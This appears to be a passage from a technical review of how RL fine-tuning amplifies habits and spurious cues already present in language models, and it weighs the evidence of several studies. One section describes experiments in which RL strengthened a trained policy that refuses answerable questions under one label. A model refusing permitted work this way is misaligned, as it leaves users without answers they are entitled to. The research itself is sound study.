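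Lovering and colleagues measured the description length of the spurious feature, MDL(s), by training a classifier to tell spurious-only examples from "neither" examples. They measured the description length of the target, MDL(t), by training a classifier to tell "both" examples from spurious-only examples, which differ only in the target. The relative extractability of the target is MDL(s)/MDL(t). In one of Cruz and colleagues' tasks, MDL(s) is 117 bits and MDL(t) is 207 bits, so the ratio is 0.57. A ratio below 1 means that the target is harder to detect than the spurious feature.

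### The experiment with PPO

Cruz and colleagues replaced classification with writing. They took a small version of GPT-2 that further training on film reviews had left with no leaning towards praise or complaint, and fine-tuned it with PPO. Each prompt was the opening of a film review with planted features, usually in a short prefix, and the model had to continue it. A separate sentiment classifier gave the prompt $x$ and the continuation $y$ together a score $M$ for how positive they were, and the reward was

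$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if the target feature is present,} \\ -M(x+y) & \text{if it is absent,} \end{cases}$$

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The model therefore had to write praise when the target was present and complaint when it was not.

In the score task, the prefix is a rating out of ten. The target feature is a high rating, and the spurious feature is the word "review" after the rating. A prompt that begins "9/10 review:" has both features, and one that begins "2/10:" has neither. The features conflict in "2/10 review:", where the rating requires complaint but the word "review" predicts praise, and in "9/10:", where the rating requires praise but the absence of "review" predicts complaint.

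As in the supervised study, the training set has no target-only prompts. A share $p$ of the prompts are spurious-only, and the rest are split equally between "both" and "neither". With 24,576 training prompts and $p = 0.2$, about 4,915 are spurious-only and the other two groups have about 9,830 each. A model that followed the word "review" would then write in the right direction on 80% of the training prompts.

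When $p = 0$, the two features agree on every training prompt. The extractability hypothesis predicts that the model will then follow the target feature if it is relatively easy to detect, and so get more reward on the two kinds of conflict prompt. Across the six tasks, the average reward on those prompts did rise with the ratio. Cruz and colleagues found the same relation for a larger GPT-2, using the smaller model's ratios, and in a second setup with four tasks about toxic text.

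The evidence hypothesis is that a larger $p$ makes the model more likely to follow the target. On spurious-only prompts the results fit it well:

| Task | Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio | $p$ needed for high reward on spurious-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space count | Even number of spaces near the start | Hyphen at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
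| Score | High rating | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Film or movie | "Film" rather than "movie" | The word "a" before it | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Dollar second | Dollar sign | Hash sign | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar first | Dollar sign, ahead of any hash | Hash sign | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Hyphen | Hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

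In numbers of prompts, the film task needed about 246 counterexamples, the score task about 1,229 and the space-counting task 12,288.

Results on the target-only prompts were mixed. Counterexamples, which contain only the spurious feature, clearly helped in the score task, and in the hyphen task the model followed the target even without them. In the other tasks, counterexamples did not reliably lead the model to write praise when only the target was present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the three groups of training prompts separately. The training reward also cannot distinguish the intended rule from the rule "write praise only if both features are present". Both rules earn full reward on every training prompt at every value of $p$, and they differ only on target-only prompts. Adding counterexamples can rule out a rule based on the spurious feature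 alone, but not this combined rule. Whether the model learns the combined rule or the intended one therefore depends on its inductive bias at every value of $p$.

In the space-counting task, the reward on "both" prompts fell sharply when $p$ was high, although the training data included such prompts. Cruz and colleagues suspect that the model never learned the target feature and wrote complaint every time. This is plausible because complaint is the right response on a share $(1+p)/2$ of the training prompts. At $p = 0.5$ that share is 75%, while the spurious rule is right on only 50%. If they are right, the model stopped using the spurious feature without learning the target, and the table's last entry for this task is misleading, because writing complaint every time also earns a high reward on spurious-only prompts.

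They also trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on digits to avoid the confusions of natural language. The network received ten digits and wrote five, and it was rewarded for an increasing sequence if the target feature was present and for a decreasing one otherwise. The spurious feature was always a 2 anywhere in the prompt. When the target was a 1 anywhere in the prompt (ratio 1.01), the network earned a reward above 0.9 with 10% spurious-only examples. When the target was matching first and last digits (ratio 0.29), it never earned a high reward on the conflict prompts at that share and needed much more evidence. Reward on the "both" prompts again fell when the target was hard and $p$ was high.

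### How far the evidence goes

The experiment supports the claim that PPO, starting from GPT-2, tends to use whichever feature is easier to extract. It does not show that RL changes any bias, because Cruz and colleagues did not fine-tune the same starting model on the same prompts with supervision. They compared their results only with those published by Lovering and colleagues. They report that their digit network did worse on target-only prompts than its supervised counterpart. RL is only one of several possible reasons for this gap, since the supervised counterpart was a different kind of network and read sequences drawn from 50,000 symbols instead of ten. On the task with matching first and last digits, its extractability ratio was also 0.001, compared with 0.29 for the digit network.

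The way extractability is measured also makes the result less surprising. Lovering and colleagues let the model's weights change while they trained the classifier, so the description length in effect summarizes how fast the model learns the feature under supervised fine-tuning. Cruz and colleagues followed the same approach. Their finding therefore means that the features a model learns quickly from labels are also the ones it uses when PPO trains it on a reward. One would expect this if the preference came mostly from the starting model and the choice of training method mattered little.

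Some of the correlation may reflect the model's ability to detect the features. Cruz and colleagues designed the space-counting task so that the model could hardly detect the target, and the hyphen task so that it could hardly detect the spurious feature. These two tasks have the most extreme ratios, at opposite ends of the range. Lovering and colleagues had checked that BERT and T5 could learn each target on its own, and Warstadt and colleagues made a similar check with their control tasks. Cruz and colleagues report no such check with PPO. Without the two extreme tasks, the ratios range only from 0.57 to 1.58. Of the remaining tasks, only the film and score tasks needed any counterexamples, and the margins of error for their ratios overlap (0.65 ± 0.05 and 0.57 ± 0.05).

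The selection of runs is another weakness. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed to earn a high reward on "neither" prompts, because they considered training not to have converged, and they do not report how many they discarded. "Neither" prompts require complaint, so this filter removes a model that always writes praise but keeps one that always writes complaint. It may well have kept runs with the failure that they suspect in the space-counting task.

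These early results come from a small model, tested with one pair of features at a time. There appears to be no published replication that measures extractability and then trains a model from 2025 or 2026 with GRPO or RLVR, though the search was limited.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared SFT with DPO and KTO, which learn from a fixed set of answers marked as good or bad. They did not test on-policy RL. They planted irrelevant regularities in 10% or 90% of the training data, such as a date in every correct answer, and trained Llama models of three sizes. DPO and KTO did better in arithmetic, while SFT did better on most questions about a document, often with accuracies around 0.40 to 0.48 against 0.30 to 0.34 for DPO and KTO. But DPO and KTO were already ahead in arithmetic when only 10% of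 the data had the planted regularity, so much of that gap may be a difference in how well the methods teach arithmetic. Overall accuracy also does not show whether a model relied on the cue.

### Newer experiments with planted cues

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a modern version of the experiment. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, which could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems. In the main runs, every factual question carried a cue, such as a made-up web-index label, and the reward depended only on the final answer. "Search when the question is factual" and "search when the cue is present" were therefore equally good rules. The conflict test added the cue to mathematics problems and compared how often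 the model searched with and without it.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model searched on 40.1% of problems with the label and 0.9% without it. On harder problems the figures were 22.6% and 2.7%. A model trained the same way without the cue showed differences of less than two points. The label barely affected accuracy on GSM8K (83.0% with it, 84.4% without), so a test of final answers alone would have missed most of the change. The trained model still did not search on about 60% of the labelled GSM8K problems, which suggests that it had learned something from the cue but continued to use the content of the question.

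Yang and colleagues then weakened the correlation, using a different cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags. When all the training questions with this cue were factual, it raised searches on the harder problems by 21.7 points. When 90% or 80% were factual, the effect was about 12 points, and at 70% it disappeared. The cue therefore still had an effect when 20% of the prompts containing it were counterexamples, whereas in the score task of Cruz and colleagues, about 10% by the same count was enough to remove the effect. These figures don't fairly compare the methods, though, because a needless search often doesn't reduce the model's reward, whereas writing praise instead of complaint always does.

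Extractability alone probably cannot explain which cues worked. All of them were fixed pieces of text, which a 7-billion-parameter model should detect easily, although Yang and colleagues did not measure this. Yet when they attached cues associated with programming, such as the header of a code notebook, to the factual questions, searches on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. It also seems to matter whether the starting model already connects the cue with the action. Attaching programming cues to the mathematics problems did not produce needless Python calls either. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, since accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions during training but stayed flat in mathematics. Their evidence for that explanation is one tool that the model learned to use and one that it did not, with a single run of 30 training steps per condition.

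They could also remove the effect by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the cue changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points. The penalty gives the two rules different rewards, so this result is not evidence of a change in inductive bias.

*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that models come to rely less on spurious correlations during RLVR. In one test, the prompt includes a misleading hint in which the user names a wrong answer as the likely one. The hint lowered GPT-4's accuracy on addition from 99.8% to 82.6%, but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with RLVR, only from 99.6% to 97.8%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because the models also differ in other ways. The finding appears to conflict with the planted-cue results but is compatible with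 them, because Fu and colleagues did not arrange for the hint to predict the reward in training, as Yang and colleagues did with their label. RL could easily make a model more sensitive to cues that helped it in training while making it less sensitive to cues that never did.

The influence of the starting model is clearest in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), where the researchers deliberately trained the competing behaviours into the model before RL. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of the same multiple-choice questions. They used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to answer half the time as "Alice", who answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and half the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then ran RL only on questions with label A, rewarding correct answers.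 Across five seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B.

A policy of answering every question would have earned the same reward under label A, and nothing in the reward favoured refusing under label B. RL strengthened a behaviour that the starting model already had, and this also produced the refusals. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and in a version where the two policies were unnamed and reasoned in different languages. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove, for an idealized mixture of fixed policies, that if two policies tie for the highest reward and some other policy earns less, the one that starts with the larger share keeps growing relative to the other throughout training. The ordinary gradient showed the same tendency in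 the four-answer example, but with single answers instead of whole policies. The researchers deliberately built the link between answering and refusing, however, and do not claim that ordinary pretraining produces links this strong.

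## Experiments in which the reward leaves the method of solution open

Planted cues are somewhat artificial, but mathematics problems are similarly ambiguous without them, because an answer checker accepts a correct solution whether it is written as a program or in prose. However, a method that produces correct answers more often also earns more reward on average, so a shift towards it isn't necessarily evidence of an inductive bias.

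### Models pretrained on known mixtures

Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained language models from scratch so they would know which kinds of solution each model had been trained on. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters, and the training data for nearly all of them included general mathematical text and code. Zhao and colleagues added one or more of three sets of solved problems to each model's data. TinyGSM has 12.3 million solutions, each written as a Python function with a fixed name. OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million, written as code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million, written in prose. A text search can therefore identify the format of almost any solution a model writes.

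They then ran RL on GSM8K, using an answer checker for the reward. In a small model pretrained on all three sets, PPO shifted nearly all solutions to the function format during the first pass through the questions, which was also when accuracy rose fastest. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 64 samples (pass@64) fell slightly towards the end, as expected from the squeezing effect.

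The winning format depended on the mixture and on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Solved problems in pretraining | Dominant format after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | Functions |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | Functions |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Functions |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code |
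| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | Prose |
| 1 billion | TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code |

The format that dominated after RL was not always the most common one at the start. With four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, the small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions as tagged code and 28% as functions, but functions became dominant. In most of the small models, the dominant format after RL was the one with the highest accuracy before RL, and to that extent the reward explains the shift.

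The softmax calculation from the theory section helps to identify the exceptions. Suppose a model chooses between two formats with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and their accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ stay fixed. Under the ordinary gradient, the gap between their logits changes at the rate

$$2p(1-p)(a_1 - a_2).$$

The starting shares affect the speed of the change, but its direction depends only on which format is more accurate. The run with eight passes is an exception. Functions were more accurate at the start, but tagged code became dominant, and the model ended with lower accuracy than the one with four passes. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of RL. GRPO also made tagged code dominant from the same starting model, which makes a chance result less likely. The formats did not earn equal reward, and training moved towards the worse one.

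The larger model pretrained on all three sets is another exception. Before RL, it used prose least often and was more accurate when it answered with functions, yet prose became dominant during RL. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, its accuracy in prose may have risen faster during training, and the assumption of fixed accuracies would be wrong. RL may favour the format that improves most readily, in which case neither a format's initial frequency nor its initial accuracy would be enough to predict the outcome.

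The clearest case of a tie is the choice of quotation marks. PPO made the solutions of a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone conform more closely to that dataset's conventions. Before PPO, the model used both single and double quotation marks around the description at the top of each function, and during PPO it settled on one kind. Quotation marks do not affect the answer, so a difference in accuracy between the two styles could not have directly caused this change.

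The KL penalty slowed the convergence in some runs. Raising its coefficient in PPO from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions in the small model, with similar final accuracy and a stable pass@64. A coefficient of zero gave about the same result as 0.001. With GRPO, even the higher coefficient did not prevent convergence on functions. In these implementations, PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward and GRPO adds it to the loss, so the same coefficient may not have the same strength in both.

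The third method, expert iteration, produced a much weaker shift. It samples 64 solutions to each question and fine-tunes the original model, with supervision, on the distinct correct ones. The fine-tuned model generates the next set of solutions, but each round of training restarts from the original model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these restarts preserve the mixture of formats. Removing duplicates probably helps too, since it reduces the extra weight given to common solutions. Expert iteration was also less accurate than PPO. From one starting model, it stayed below 45% after three rounds, while PPO reached 60%, so the shift may have been weaker partly because training had not progressed as far.

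These results are much easier to interpret because the experimenters controlled pretraining. Increasing the passes over OpenMathInstruct1 from four to eight changed which format dominated after RL, although the two starting models wrote the formats in similar proportions, so sampling their outputs alone would have given little reason to expect different results. Most RL research starts from models such as Qwen, whose makers have not disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code used in pretraining. An unexpected preference after RL could therefore come from the training method or from data that nobody outside the company can inspect.

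Some of the improvement carried over to harder problems. After PPO on GSM8K, the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model whose only set of solved problems in pretraining was TinyGSM improved from 4.8% to 9.6%. Models gained most when their pretraining data included synthetic problems similar to the test problems. Accuracy with a single answer hardly changed on recent problems from AIME, a harder competition.

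### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed information about correctness from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO under five reward rules. Before training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4%.

| Reward | Which answers earned 1 | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps, in points |
|---|---|---|
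| Ground truth | Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Answers matching the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Answers matching a wrong majority answer, on questions where the majority was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in the required box | 13.8 |

The results depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved under every reward except the random one. The Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models gained little or nothing from random and incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

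Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that could explain the difference. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it could not run the code and had to generate the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% on those solutions and 28.0% on the rest. Under the uninformative rewards, the share of solutions containing code rose above 90%, within about 15 steps for most of the rewards and more slowly for the random one. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from prose to code.

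Shao and colleagues also directly changed the model's habit of using Python. Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but the same prompt lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy by 21.6 points. When they gave the format reward only to answers without Python, it no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation. They mention that a decline in repetitive text may also have helped.

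### How a random reward could have a direction

Clipping, which limits changes in token probability, has been proposed to explain why GRPO's updates don't cancel under random rewards, even though the advantages average zero. Suppose clipping applies when the ratio of new to old probability is below 0.8 or above 1.2. Between these limits, random increases and decreases cancel on average. Above 1.2, clipping blocks further increases but still allows decreases, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below 0.8, it blocks further decreases, so the average update raises it.

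A token with probability 0.5 can cross both limits, at 0.4 and 0.6. A very likely token cannot cross the upper limit, so it never receives the downward push. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85, which would have to reach 1.02. Because only the upward push remains for such tokens, repeated updates could strengthen what the model already does most often, even though the reward favours nothing.

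When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, the random reward no longer reliably increased accuracy or the use of code. But results varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but they present clipping more firmly as the explanation in the revised abstract of February 2026. They also acknowledge there that the large gains on Qwen "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

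### The contamination reply

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. From this alone, the model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none of the endings and answered only 2% correctly.

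They also found that the starting accuracy was misleadingly low. Qwen's base models do much worse when the question comes in the official chat template, and much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to its accuracy without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the original team, similarly reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%.

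To avoid contamination, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps and trained models on them. Correct rewards steadily improved performance. Random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, which faded as the problems got longer, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed performance.

The partial-prompt test is strong evidence of contamination. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because it also changed the type of problem, the training set and the reward, which gave partial credit for near misses. For example, writing code that the model cannot run may help with a word problem but do little for a long sum. However, data from the original experiment also support contamination as the cause. On AIME 2024, the random reward improved accuracy by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after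 the models' training data ended, the rewards other than ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Memorization and the code habit may also be partly the same thing. Shao and colleagues suspect that Qwen saw many solutions with code during pretraining, and Wu and colleagues found code in Qwen's answers to truncated problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorization account with an analysis of the network's layers, but it assumes that any question the model answers correctly only after RL was leaked, so it presupposes memorization more than it tests for it.

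### The clipping reply

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derive a bound on how much the upper clipping limit can change the training objective under random rewards, and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, making the model more deterministic. They find that lower entropy alone does not guarantee better performance; it helps only if the model concentrates on good answers.

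This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because clipping could concentrate a model's output on what it already tends to produce without providing any information about what is correct. The effect on accuracy would then depend on the starting model. The findings conflict more directly on which models improve. Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models, and argue that contamination of Qwen-Math therefore cannot be the full explanation. Wu and colleagues found little or no benefit for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

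Wu and colleagues reproduced the central observation that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score rises under random rewards, and no one has challenged the finding that the model wrote code more often. The replies cast serious doubt on the suggestion that such rewards bring out strong mathematical reasoning, and the roles of clipping and contamination remain unsettled.

### Random reward as a control

A random reward is still useful as an experimental control. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward checkers, give a formula that shows why. If a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

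$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

If the reward is 1 with probability $\gamma$ regardless of the answer, then $\rho^+ = \gamma$ and $\rho^- = 1-\gamma$, so $J = 0$ for every $\gamma$. Any consistent change in a run with this reward must come from the starting model and the update procedure. If a habit grows as much under random reward as under correct reward, we have little reason to think the correct reward caused it.

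The control needs several seeds, and the runs under both rewards should use the same prompts and clipping settings. The result may also differ between algorithms and models. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and reversed the rewards on half the questions, which also makes $J$ zero. The model learned nothing. When they reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, it still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with clean rewards.

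A control run with a random reward can show which habits the training procedure amplifies on its own, but an informative reward may reverse the effect. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code on 325 of the 500 test problems before training. After 150 steps, it used code on 410 with the random reward and 237 with the correct one. Under the correct reward, code use first rose, then fell as the model's prose solutions improved.

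These experiments provide good evidence that RL can amplify habits already present in the starting model. They provide much less evidence about whether an amplified habit carries over to unfamiliar tasks, because the researchers mostly counted solution formats on problems like those used in training. Even before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, but it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story. To find out how far the amplified habit extends, researchers would have to measure how often it appears on such rewritten problems before and after RL, and then on tasks outside mathematics.

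## Tests of a model's preferences without further training

Researchers can test a trained model's inductive bias with prompts, without changing its weights. Running the same prompts before and after RL would show whether RL changed that bias, but only if changes in accuracy or confidence don't also affect the score, which is hard to ensure.

### Prompts that fit two rules

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) applies the conflict test to prompts. In one task, positive film reviews are labeled 1 and negative restaurant reviews are labeled 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. After 16 such examples, the model labels a positive restaurant review. Each rule's score is the share of test inputs on which the model's answer matches that rule. Because the two rules disagree on every test input, their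 scores add up to 100%, and a score of 50% means the model has no overall preference.

One study compared two versions of GPT-3, the original Davinci and the instruction-tuned Text-Davinci-002, on 1,200 test inputs for each pair of rules that could explain the labels. Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to cues such as length or punctuation, but they differed on tasks with pairs of texts. In one of these tasks, the label could mean either that the first sentence implied the second or that the text came from a government document rather than from fiction. Davinci followed the genre on 87.9% of test inputs and Text-Davinci-002 on 28.7%.

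Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less standard rule. When the labels were words related to the genre instead of 0 and 1, Text-Davinci-002 followed the genre on 95.5% of inputs. Steering it towards a rule based on shared words was much harder. Even when half the examples fitted only that rule, the model followed it on 51.9% of inputs, up from 39.2%. As in the inoculation tests on RoBERTa, the strength of the preference depended on the competing rule.

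The comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the two versions differ in both pretraining data and instruction tuning, and training on human feedback need not involve RL. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed Text-Davinci-002 to similar tasks. If so, its results may simply reflect that exposure.

### Smooth and rough functions

*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way before and after both SFT and RL. Each prompt lists pairs of input and output numbers, and the model predicts the output for a new input. Many functions fit any such list, so the prediction depends on which kinds of function the model is biased toward.

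They describe these expectations with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, here as a function of the distance $\delta$ between them. With a length scale of 1, the two main kernels are

$$k_{\text{rough}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2 e^{-\delta}, \qquad k_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \sigma_f^2 e^{-\delta^2/2},$$

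known as the Matérn ½ and the squared exponential. At a distance of 0.1, the correlation between two values is 0.905 under the first and 0.995 under the second. Functions drawn from the first are jagged, while those drawn from the second are smooth curves. A longer length scale $\ell$ makes values stay similar over greater distances.

After some examples, a Gaussian process predicts a normal distribution for the next output. If $K$ is the covariance matrix of the observed outputs $\mathbf{y}$, including noise of variance $\sigma_\epsilon^2$, and $k_*$ holds the covariances between the new value and the observed ones, the mean and variance are

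$$m = k_*^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad v = \sigma_f^2 - k_*^\top K^{-1}k_* + \sigma_\epsilon^2.$$

The likelihood score of a model's answer $\hat y$ under a kernel is then

$$\log p(\hat y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v) - \frac{(\hat y - m)^2}{2v}.$$

Akata and colleagues average this score over many answers and use the kernel with the highest average to approximate the model's inductive bias.

They tested Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each kernel, at length scales of 1 and 8, they drew 200 functions, evaluated each at 50 random inputs between 0 and 29, and gave the model between 0 and 49 examples. They compared its errors with two references. Gaussian-process regression with the right kernel is the best possible predictor on average, so its error is a lower bound. The upper reference is a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the output of the closest input seen. At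 distance $d$, the difference between two noisy outputs has variance $V(d) = 2\sigma_f^2 + 2\sigma_\epsilon^2 - 2k(d)$, so the rule's expected error is $\sqrt{2V(d)/\pi}$, averaged over the likely distances. (The paper's final formula omits the square root on $V$, though its derivation includes it.) The Qwen models' errors were well below the nearest-neighbour reference and generally approached those of the regression, so simple copying is unlikely to explain their predictions.

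On functions of a single input, the models' answers scored highest under the rough kernel and lowest under the smooth one, whichever kernel had generated the data. Akata and colleagues therefore trained the models on smooth functions with $\ell = 8$, with either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty, updating only small matrices added to each layer. The GRPO reward was the negative absolute error of the last number in the answer, limited to −10 at worst, while an answer with no number received −11. They saved checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. On new functions, both methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model's errors closer to the regression baseline.

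The scores under the smooth training kernel after 2,000 steps were as follows:

| Parameters | Test functions | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion | Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion | Rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

In the smaller model, both methods made the answers on smooth functions more likely under the training kernel. On rough functions, SFT lowered the score and GRPO raised it. Akata and colleagues conclude that both methods shift the inductive bias towards the training data. They relate the difference on rough functions to the claim, from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), that RL generalizes better than SFT. In the larger model, however, SFT lowered the score even on smooth functions. (The supplement's column of differences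 prints this as a rise.)

### What the likelihood score responds to

The score has a serious flaw, which Akata and colleagues call variance inflation. A rough kernel predicts a broad range of outputs, so inaccurate answers lower the score under it only slightly. They replaced the language model with a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel and had it predict smooth functions. Its answers scored much higher under the rough kernel than under the smooth one. The score therefore cannot establish that Qwen-3 has a rough bias, because it misclassifies a learner known to have a smooth one.

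Greater accuracy alone also raises the score, and by more under smoother kernels. Suppose the rough kernel predicts with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the smooth one with 0.05, and that before training the model's answer is 0.3 away from both means. Training reduces both distances to 0.1. The score then rises by

$$\frac{0.3^2 - 0.1^2}{2v},$$

which is 0.44 under the rough kernel and 16 under the smooth one. The model has moved equally close to both predictions, yet it appears to have shifted strongly towards smoothness.

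The published scores fit this pattern. For the 8-billion-parameter model on smooth functions, GRPO raised the score by 131 under the smooth kernel with $\ell = 1$ and by 2,400 with $\ell = 8$, where predictions are narrower. Before any of this training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than the smaller one on both kinds of function at every length scale listed. In Llama-3.1-8B, both SFT and GRPO raised the score under all the kernels, which Akata and colleagues attribute to less noisy predictions.

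The size of the scores also suggests noise. Since the stated noise variance is 0.001, $v$ must be at least that large. An average of −6,390 would require a root-mean-square error of at least 3.6, but the stated settings put nearly all the outputs within about 0.15 of zero. Either a few extreme answers dominate the average, or the published numbers are not the per-prediction averages that their caption describes. In the first case, a method that only removed the extreme answers would produce a large apparent shift.

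The correction proposed in the supplement adds a single extra variance $\tau^2$, fitted to the data, to the predictions of all the kernels. In the example above, with $\tau = 0.3$, the gains become 0.22 and 0.43. This removes most of the distortion, though better accuracy still raises both scores. With the correction, the base models' answers are more likely under smoother kernels, though this depends partly on the data, and shorter length scales still score higher. So the preference for rough functions is at least partly an artefact. Akata and colleagues report corrected scores only for the base models, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning moved the models towards the smooth kernel in particular.

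The results on rough functions are the most informative because a model that had acquired a bias towards smoothness would smooth over rough data too, moving its answers towards the smooth kernel's predictions. After SFT, the answers moved away from those predictions at $\ell = 8$, which suggests that SFT did not create a general preference for smooth functions. GRPO's gains on both kinds of data are equally consistent with a new general preference and with a reduction in noise. SFT trains the model to reproduce the spread of noisy outputs, while GRPO's reward, which is based on absolute error, is highest on average for the median. GRPO could therefore make sampled answers less scattered even if both methods left the model with the same expectations about functions.

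Akata and colleagues also ran GRPO with the likelihood score as the reward and found no difference that affected their interpretation. That run shows that RL can raise the score, but the increase is weak evidence of a change in inductive bias because training rewarded the score directly. A better measure would be whether the answers on rough functions move closer to the smooth kernel's mean than to the rough kernel's, after accounting for the overall reduction in error.

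### Probable and improbable answers

An older line of work looks for traces of next-word prediction in a model's mistakes. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with RL to reason before answering. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but o1's accuracy ranged from 47% when the correct answer was improbable text to 92% when it was probable.

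McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task. For acronyms, the common version takes the first letter of each word and the rare version takes the second. Earlier models did much worse on rare versions, whereas o1 scored 100% on the common acronym task and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. When a sorting task was made harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. Two versions of a task can therefore still differ in difficulty for a model when its accuracy on both is nearly perfect.

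These cipher tests show how much a model's errors still depend on which text was probable in pretraining. They don't measure a choice between equally rewarded answers, because a cipher has only one correct solution. They also can't show how much RL reduced the effect of pretraining, because OpenAI has not released o1's starting model, and the earlier models in the comparison had different training.

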